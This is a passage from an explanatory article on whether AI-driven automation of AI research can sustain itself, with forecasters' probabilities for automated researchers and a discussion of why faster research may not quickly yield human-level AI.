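If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the fourfold estimate is right, the loop already sustains itself. But research input may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and make the requirement harder to meet. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

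The paper concludes that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The claim that it's getting stronger is safer, because reported productivity gains have risen, while the claim that it can't yet sustain itself depends on numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts about automated AI research differ a lot, partly because they concern different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that is the company's own goal and shouldn't count as an independent prediction. According to Fortune (2026), the system would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision than the intern needs. The forecasts below come with probabilities. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of making predictions.

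| Who and when | What would have to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | Growth in effective compute becomes three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts, August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Davidson, 2025 | Effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware | 10–40% |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI system exists that could build its own successor without help | 60% |

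Clark's event could happen without the others. An AI system might be able to build its successor and still run short of compute, or each successor might be only slightly better than the last. The forecasts from August 2025 also came before most of the measurements in this section, so the same people might give higher numbers now.

None of these events means that human-level AI has arrived. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI system could become superb at programming and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, and stay mediocre at work where good results are hard to recognise. People learn most jobs by doing them, and AI companies have few records of how a good negotiator or hospital manager makes decisions. Automated researchers can't easily generate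 practice for AI systems in these jobs if they can't tell good work from bad.

Automated AI researchers might invent a way of learning that needs far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Human-level AI could then follow automated AI research quite quickly. Otherwise, companies might have to collect experience one occupation at a time, in which case faster research would shorten the wait for human-level AI much less.
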